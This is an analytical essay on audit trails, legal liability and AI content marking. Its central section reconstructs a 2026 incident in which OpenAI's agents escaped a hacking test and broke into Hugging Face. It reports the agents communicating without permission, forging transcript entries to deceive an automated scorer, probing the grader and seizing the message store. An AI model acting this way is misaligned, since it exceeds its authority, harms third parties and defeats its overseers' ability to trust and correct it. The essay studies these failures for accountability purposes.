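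It is hard to measure how many accidents flight recorders have prevented, since almost every airliner has them and flying has become safer for many other reasons. A firm that expects to pay damages because of its own audit trail has a reason to keep as few records as possible, but the law requires airlines to have recorders. American law also bars lawyers from using the NTSB's conclusions about an accident's cause as evidence in a suit for damages.

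### Who reads the record and what happens next

The three kinds of recorder differ in what they capture and in how people use them.

| Recorder | What it captures | Who uses it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic truck log | Driving hours, but not tiredness or risky driving | Roadside inspectors, occasionally | Penalties or an order to stop driving |
| Fleet recorder in the European trial | How the driver behaves on the road | The fleet and its drivers | Feedback to the driver |
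| Flight recorder | The aircraft's movements and cockpit sound | Accident investigators | Changes to training, design or rules across the industry |

Inspectors rarely check any one truck. Scott, Balthrop and Miller think this is why violations among owner-operators levelled off at 5 or 6 per cent of inspections instead of disappearing. The further fall after April 2018 suggests that penalties mattered as well as the devices, although more drivers may also have installed the devices by then.

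An employer can read the data every day, but its interests are mixed. LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes* argues that companies built their own surveillance on the mandate, because the devices came bundled with other monitoring tools. A carrier could use the extra data to coach a driver who brakes too hard, or to press a tired driver to continue because his log shows two legal hours left. Because of this risk, FMCSA included measures against harassment in its 2015 rule. After the Virginia crash, the NTSB urged Triton to coach drivers with video from its trucks, because it had found that driver-facing cameras make coaching more effective.

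An owner-operator has no manager to do any of this. He sets his own schedule and keeps whatever he earns by driving faster, which may partly explain why unsafe driving rose most among drivers like him. Insurers and customers can still respond, because a carrier's safety score falls when police record violations. According to the University of Arkansas summary, a carrier with a bad score can lose business and pay higher insurance premiums. For a driver who is rarely stopped, though, these losses may be much less certain than the $54 he could earn today.

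## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: what records showed about responsibility

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of their actions but did not know whose agents they were. Four days later, OpenAI found that they were probably its own. The break-in tests whether an audit trail can show who should pay after an accident, whereas Congress wanted truck logs to prevent accidents.

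### How the companies found the connection

OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it believed was isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the models, acting as agents, compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had alerted law enforcement, but it could not tell whether the attacker had tricked a company's hosted model into breaking its rules or had used a model that anyone can download.

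At that point, Hugging Face had suffered a loss but did not know which developer to sue, because more than one had models that might have been capable of the attack.

OpenAI did not suspect itself either. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack.

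Each company held half of the evidence. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but the quick match was partly luck. The alert of 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier (2026) quotes it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered many of the details from the agents' own logs on a third party's machine that the agents had used as a base. It then matched those details to its own records. If somebody had reset that machine first, Hugging Face would have known much less about what the agents did before they reached its systems.

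OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. The researchers had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning.

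The researchers established from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Since OpenAI owned both models, the split makes little difference to who should pay. If the agents had come from two companies, a court could have used the split to help divide the damages.

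#### What stayed unclear

The records had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to estimate the order of events. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also estimate that the records cover only a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on their main message board.

Some of the records were false. The agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to deceive it. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The researchers found only small, obvious tests of this trick but could not rule out subtler uses. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless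 the monitors read a separate record.

The researchers also could not be certain that the messages were complete. Agents had gained control of the system that stored the messages by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered them.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far more than three people could read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. Because the same model had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it had misled them.

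Investigators disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face and OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The motive would not change what OpenAI owed under strict liability, but it does affect which training fix would prevent a repeat.

#### What OpenAI knew beforehand

In a negligence case, a court would want to know what OpenAI's staff had noticed before the attack and how they had responded. The outside researchers could not answer this, because OpenAI set the scope of their review, which did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though the researchers state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions.

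The best evidence about the warnings therefore comes from OpenAI. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken over part of the software supporting the tests. They shut that software down and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

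A jury might see carelessness in this, or staff struggling with something nobody had seen before. Either way, OpenAI had useful records two weeks before the attack, but nobody who both understood them and had the authority to stop the test. It has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

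METR has called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The investigations could take weeks or months.

### Has anybody paid?

Hugging Face has demanded $100 million from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face said the agents had reached no customer content other than five datasets, so investigation, repairs and damage to its reputation probably make up much of its loss. By early October 2026, there was no public sign of a settlement or an insurance payment.

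The first known lawsuit came from a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint relies on a Californian rule that took effect in January. The rule prevents a defendant that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Transcripts showing that no employee ordered the attack would therefore not be enough to clear OpenAI, though it can still dispute other parts of the claim, such as whether it acted "knowingly".

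The suit would not compensate Hugging Face even if it succeeded. It seeks a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other companies' systems without permission and requiring OpenAI to change how it develops AI, as ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. LASST says it was harmed by having to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public about the incident. A court may find this harm too indirect. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

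### How delay protects whoever caused the harm

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and learned the likely culprit within a week of the attack. An incident involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to discover and report. An AI agent gained access on 18 June 2026, but the company behind the agent learned of this only in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

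A long delay before a victim learns of an intrusion reduces its chance of being paid. Computer systems routinely overwrite old logs, engineers rebuild machines, and employees leave or forget what they saw. Even if the developer's records survive, the victim may have deleted its own because it did not know there was anything to investigate. The victim cannot sue over an intrusion it does not know about, and in some places the time limit for a claim may already be running.

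In a hypothetical example, a break-in costs the victim $10 million. The victim has a 60 per cent chance of proving its case if it discovers the break-in within a week, but only a 20 per cent chance if it takes three months. Late discovery therefore cuts the developer's expected payment after the break-in from $6 million to $2 million. A better monitoring system would remove that $4 million saving, which gives the developer a financial reason not to buy one.

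### What a log needs to contain

The July records suggest what a court or insurer would need from an audit trail.

| What to record | What it helps to settle | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Which company's model acted | Hugging Face could not identify the model from its own log |
| Instructions | Whether a person asked for the harmful act | Transcripts showed that the task allowed only one intended method |
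| Each use of a tool, with its exact time | What the agent did, and in what order | Researchers had to estimate most of the times |
| Permissions | Whether the agent went beyond its authority | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task |
| Protection against alteration | Whether anyone can trust the record | About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries |
| A copy outside the developer's control | Whether others can check the record | OpenAI chose what the researchers could examine and publish |

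It is fairly easy to make a log that reveals later changes. A program can compute a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. Each new entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, so anyone who edits entry 500 has to recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change. If an outside body already holds the original fingerprint of entry 1,000, the new one will not match it, which reveals the edit.

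This method cannot detect an entry that was false from the start, like those the agents created. An agent's account of its work is poor evidence of what it did, though useful evidence of its reasoning, so to prevent false entries the developer has to record each command as the computer runs it, on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

Fingerprints also cannot restore a deleted log, but they can show that it existed, which would help a victim ask the court to assume the worst about its contents. Full protection requires a complete second copy, held, for example, by an auditor or insurer.

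### What the law requires

None of the main AI laws and agreements clearly requires a log like this for an internal test.

| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems record events automatically, and firms keep the logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
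| California AB 1405 | As introduced: AI auditors enrol with the state | Planned for 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | 2028 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary |

The EU rules come closest to requiring an audit trail. Article 12 requires developers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control. If the Medicare incident had involved a system under these rules, whoever controlled the logs of 18 June would have had to keep them until at least 18 December, and the government would have had more than three months after the report to ask for them.

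Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly describes the purposes of a log, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system, and leaves its contents to the developer. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. It does not require an outside copy of the log. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before release, so it would probably not have covered OpenAI's test even if the logging rules had already applied.

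#### Reporting deadlines

California's and New York's laws focus on reporting incidents to the state. The definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether the July attack qualified. If it did, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it. New York's shorter limit would have required a report by 23 July, had that law been in force. OpenAI made its public announcement before both dates.

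Both deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident. Even if the company in the Medicare case learned of the access only on 31 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September, a week before it told the government. But no such limit would have shortened the weeks before the company found out. A developer that rarely checks its logs therefore has more time to report an incident than one that checks them every hour, unless the law also requires it to check.

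California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law, so a company whose systems an agent had entered might never see the report on the incident. A duty to tell the victim directly would do more to raise the developer's expected payment.

#### Audits and the White House Accord

An audit can find a bad log before anyone needs it. For example, an auditor could pick 100 past actions at random and check whether the developer can show which model took each one and with whose permission. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain kinds of work and let the public report their misconduct, but would not itself have required developers to hire an auditor.

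President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also covers outside audits and has the advantage of applying immediately. But the companies can ignore it without breaking the law, and a victim cannot sue them for doing so. An auditor whose access depends on the developer's goodwill is in much the same position as the researchers who visited OpenAI in July and August.

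### Cost and secrecy

Storing the records costs far less than analysing them. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 5 million tokens of about four characters each, the set would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied, to study one week of activity. That is a large sum for a start-up whose agent issued a few wrong refunds, but only 0.4 per cent of what Hugging Face is demanding. A law could require every developer to keep logs, but require full investigations only for serious incidents.

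Privacy is a more serious difficulty. A hospital's log of the instructions it gave an AI agent might contain patients' names and diagnoses, and a log of tool use might contain passwords. A second copy of this data gives thieves another target. Hugging Face faced a similar problem when investigating the attack. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so it ran an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Encryption, strict limits on access and a fixed deletion date would reduce the risk, though deleting logs early also destroys evidence.

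Trade secrets limit what outsiders can publish more than what they can study. OpenAI gave the researchers unredacted transcripts but allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and it removed some details of how it had trained the research model. A court could similarly let experts read a log in confidence. The outside body would not need to see the log for routine protection. A fingerprint is typically 32 bytes, so a developer that deposited one every hour would hand over about 280 kilobytes a year without revealing what its agents had done.

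### The temptation to record less

A company that keeps good records may be creating evidence against itself. LASST's suit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before the attack (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI had described the alerts of 27 June and 5 July in its own report a month earlier. Another developer might conclude that it should investigate less thoroughly or publish less. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

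Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident. Good records would help its engineers halve that chance, but would also raise the victims' chance of winning from 25 to 60 per cent.

| Developer's choice | Yearly chance of accident | Victims' chance of winning | Expected payment a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | 10% | 25% | $2.5m |
| Good records | 5% | 60% | $3m |
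| No records, but courts presume liability | 10% | 90% | $9m |

The records would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year, but the developer saves $500,000 by not keeping them. If courts presume that a developer without proper records is liable, keeping them becomes $6 million a year cheaper than not keeping them. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, courts will similarly presume a defect if a company refuses to hand over evidence, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A presumption is harder to apply when the victim cannot tell which developer should have had the records, as was the case for Hugging Face on 16 July.

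Strict liability would remove part of a developer's temptation to omit or lose damaging records. The developer would lose little by recording that its staff ignored a warning, unless the victim could also claim punitive damages. But it would still gain by losing the records that connect its agents to the accident, so an outside copy matters most for those records.

Lawmakers could also bar investigators' conclusions from court but allow the underlying logs as evidence, much as American law does after air crashes. A developer's engineers and outside researchers could then write frankly about what went wrong, and victims could still obtain the alerts, the timestamps and the name of whoever decided to let a test continue.

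## Compulsory marks of origin on AI output

China, the European Union and California now require AI companies to mark at least some of what their systems produce. A mark of origin accompanies the output, so anyone who receives a picture or a recording can look for one, whereas a developer's log stays on the developer's computers until somebody obtains it.

Provenance can mean two kinds of evidence. Marks on content show that an AI system made or altered a file. Records of process show which model did a piece of work, which tools it used and who approved it. The new laws require marks on content, but records of process are more relevant to the largest risks.

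### How a file carries evidence of its origin

The most common standard for signed origin data comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Infostart's Hungarian news article *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) compares the data to a birth certificate attached to the file.

Suppose a newspaper receives a picture of a burning power station that a commercial image generator made. The generator's software recorded which system made the picture and when, added a fingerprint computed from the picture, and signed the record with the company's secret key. It also attached a certificate from an outside authority confirming that the key belongs to the company.

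The newspaper's software computes the fingerprint again. If anyone has changed a single pixel since the signing, the two fingerprints will differ. The software then checks the signature and whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted authorities. Nobody checks whether the power station really burned. The newspaper learns only that a particular company made the statement and that the file is unchanged, and it has to decide whether to believe the company.

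Signed data is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. Converting or reposting a file can remove it, according to ChannelNews' *AI Act*, a French article on the European rules. A watermark is part of the content. Google's SynthID, for example, makes tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's frequencies that people don't notice but a detector can find.

A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words. Where several words would do equally well, the model slightly favours those selected by a secret key. Suppose it picks a favoured word 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. A 1,000-word essay would then contain about 600 favoured words, compared with about 500, give or take 16, in an essay without a watermark. But a 20-word message would contain about 12 instead of 10, which could easily be chance. The method therefore works better on a student's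 essay than on a short fraudulent text message, and rewriting the text can destroy the pattern.

Sources disagree about how durable image watermarks are. Infostart reports that they can survive cropping and compression. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the technology as in its infancy and says that common software can remove the marks relatively easily. Both could be right if they are describing different watermarks.

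| Result of a check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature | The named company signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the statement is true, and who asked for the output |
| Watermark found | The file probably passed through that company's system | Whether AI invented the scene or only altered a real one |
| No mark | Very little | Whether a person made the file, an AI system left it unmarked, or the mark was lost |

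Marks can also be false. Someone who stole a company's secret key could sign files in its name. The Californian committee warns that a genuine video could end up with an AI watermark. A politician filmed taking a bribe could then dismiss the video as fake.

### What the three laws require

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | September 2025 | 2 August 2026, but 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026, with a new version since 30 September 2026 |
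| Output covered | Text, images, audio and video | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Main duty on AI companies | Visible or embedded identifiers | Machine-readable marks | Hidden marks and a free tool for checking them |
| Maximum penalty | Depends on which law the company broke | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |

Article 50 of the AI Act sets out the European duty to mark AI output. Amendments in 2026 gave companies with systems already on the market four extra months to add marks, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Professional users have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Correcting the spelling does not count as a review,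 according to Hamit's *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (2026).

A voluntary European code describes how to comply. It calls for both signed data and watermarks, because signed data holds more information and watermarks are harder to lose. About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Anyone using another method must show that it meets the law's requirements.

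California rewrote its law within weeks of it taking effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the changes. The law used to cover only systems with more than a million monthly users, but now covers any generative system open to the Californian public. The hidden mark must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but the whole duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. Given the committee's low opinion of watermarks, companies have ample grounds to dispute what is feasible.

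The old law also required companies to offer users a visible label, a requirement the new law drops. The bill's author worried that visible labels would lead people to assume that everything unlabeled was authentic. A campaign group objected that visible labels are the easiest kind for consumers to use. Both points are fair, but without a visible label, the public depends on platforms and checking tools to reveal the hidden label.

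Systems that mainly help people with disabilities are exempt until 2029. A person who has lost the ability to speak may use an AI voice in every conversation, and a label could wrongly suggest that the words were not their own.

#### Penalties and enforcement

A company that broke the Californian law in one respect for a whole year would owe about $1.8 million, based on the penalty in an analysis for the California Legislature. That sum might worry a start-up but not a leading developer. The European maximum would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. But both laws penalise missing marks rather than harm, so a company that marks everything properly owes nothing under them even if criminals use its pictures to steal millions.

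The Californian law also gives developers a reason not to monitor their licensees closely. If a developer knows that a licensee has changed its system so that the system no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But the developer has no duty to find out what licensees are doing, so it may never have to act if it doesn't check.

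China has the clearest record of enforcement. In April 2026, its internet regulator found that ByteDance's Jianying and Maoxiang apps and its Jimeng AI website had not properly labelled AI content. AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* reports that the authorities ordered changes and penalised those responsible, but did not say how.

In about a month, six video platforms added labels to more than 600,000 videos, according to People's Daily Online's *China's cyberspace regulator tightens rules on short-form video content labeling* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by September a wider campaign had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. The first figure includes staged and fictional videos made without AI, and the second includes impersonation, violent content and false news.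 Neither of these totals from the regulator shows what share of AI content in China carries a label, or whether that share has risen.

### How many marks reach the viewer

A mark helps a viewer only if the AI service attaches it, the platform keeps it, and the platform shows it. If each step worked four times out of five, only about half of AI output would reach viewers with a visible sign of its origin.

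Tests in 2025 found worse results. Researchers at Maastricht University led by Bram Rijsbosch examined 50 widely used image generators and judged that 19 (38 per cent) marked their output adequately. The publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them. The Washington Post uploaded one fake video to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it was not real.

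All three tests came before the European and Californian duties began, so they show what companies did when marking was mostly voluntary. Hamit reports TikTok's claim that it has tagged more than 3 billion videos, but that count includes videos whose creators disclosed the use of AI themselves. Repeating the 2025 tests now would be much more informative.

What a missing mark means also depends on how common marks are. Suppose half of the 1,000 images on a website come from AI systems, and 30 per cent of those show a mark. Of the 850 unmarked images, 350 are AI-made, so the absence of a mark only lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 50 to 41 per cent. If 95 per cent of the AI images showed a mark, only about 5 per cent of the unmarked ones would be AI-made, and people could reasonably begin to rely on the absence of a mark. Fraudsters would exploit that trust by choosing tools that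 leave no mark.

A California law requires large platforms, from January 2027, to detect standard origin data, let users see it, and not knowingly remove it (CalMatters, *AB 853*, 2025). Platforms can ignore marks that do not follow a widely adopted standard, according to CalMatters' *AB 2713* (2026). Makers of cameras and recorders must start adding origin data in 2028. An editor could then look for evidence that a photograph came from a camera, instead of relying on the lack of an AI mark.

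### Fraud, hacking and open models

Marks are most useful against fraud and impersonation. The Californian committee describes a case in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after a video call where the apparent chief financial officer and everyone else except the victim were fake. A mark could have stopped the transfer if the criminals' software had added one and the victim's software had checked for it. It might also have helped the police, because its unique identifier could lead them to the company whose software made the video and then to a customer's account.

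The developer's expected payment would rise much less. A mark can prove that the developer's system made the video, but the victim would still need legal grounds to make the developer pay for what its customer did. Like good logs, marks could also make a developer easier to sue, so fines for missing marks would have to outweigh the advantage of leaving them out.

Marks on content are even less useful for tracing the accidents that could bankrupt a developer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran commands and used stolen credentials, so a watermark on images would not have helped identify them. Someone who used a model's advice to make a biological weapon might leave no text behind, and investigators who did find some would need to know which company's detector to use. A mark could still help where deception is one step in a larger attack, for example if a criminal used a cloned voice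 to get a password from an engineer at a power company.

Openly released models create a further gap. A company that runs its own model can add a mark after the model produces its output, so even a user who tricks the model into breaking its rules receives a marked file. A user who runs an open model at home controls that step and can skip it. From 2027, websites that distribute models in California may not knowingly offer any that lack the required marking functions, according to La Nación's *California AI Transparency Act*. The rule does not cover what people do with a model after they download it.

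Catalini and colleagues defend open models on other grounds. They argue that determined criminals can already get around the safeguards on closed models, and that openness lets many more researchers find and fix faults. They expect better defence to outweigh easier misuse, but accept that this is an empirical question. Even if they are right, a victim still could not trace an unmarked output to whoever ran the model.

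### Signing the work as well as the output

Records of how an output was produced could fill part of this gap. For example, an AI agent that approved a loan could attach a signed record of the model version, the data and tools it used, and the employee who authorised it. This record would make the decision easier to check.

A provenance record saves more when more of the cost of a check comes from finding out how the agent reached its decision. In the earlier loan example, a review costs $150 but is worth at most $100 to the bank. If $70 of the cost goes on tracing the decision, a record that cuts this part to $5 reduces the total to $85, and the bank starts checking. If only $30 goes on tracing, the same record reduces the total to $125, and the bank still doesn't check. A signature can show which data the model used, but somebody still has to judge whether the borrower is likely to repay.

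The same record could let careful firms charge more. Suppose half the firms that sell AI-prepared tax returns pay an accountant $120 to check each one. A checked return is worth $300 to a customer and an unchecked one $100. If customers can't tell them apart, they will pay about $200 for either, so a firm that stops checking saves $120 per return and can still charge the same price. If a signed record proved that an accountant had approved a return, that return could sell for $300, which is $200 more than an unchecked one and more than enough to cover the check.

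Catalini and colleagues derive this "provenance premium" from their model and offer no data on actual prices. The premium also depends on the signal being hard to fake. An accountant who signs 500 returns a day without reading them produces the same signature as one who reads each page. If every seller had to attach a provenance record, having one would earn nothing extra, and buyers would pay more only for what it showed, such as a human check.

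For the largest risks, the more important use of process records is to connect an agent's actions to someone who can be made to pay. An agent could sign each request it sends to another company with a key registered to its operator. The receiving company would check the signature and keep a copy, so it would not depend on the operator's own log after an accident. Car number plates similarly help an injured cyclist find the owner and the owner's insurer, even though they don't make anyone drive carefully.

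An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, does not identify its operator. Signed requests would work better where an agent needs another company's cooperation, such as when it rents computing power, makes a payment or orders laboratory materials. The supplier could refuse any request that did not name a responsible operator, and could also ask for proof of insurance.

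None of the three marking laws requires such records. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* suggests that prompts and generation logs could become relevant in lawsuits alongside marks, but Article 50 requires only marks and disclosures. A law on AI agents would have to specify which requests need a signature, who issues the keys, and who pays if someone steals one. It would also have to cover nearly all suppliers of the most dangerous goods and services, since a criminal turned away by one company could go to another that accepted anonymous orders.
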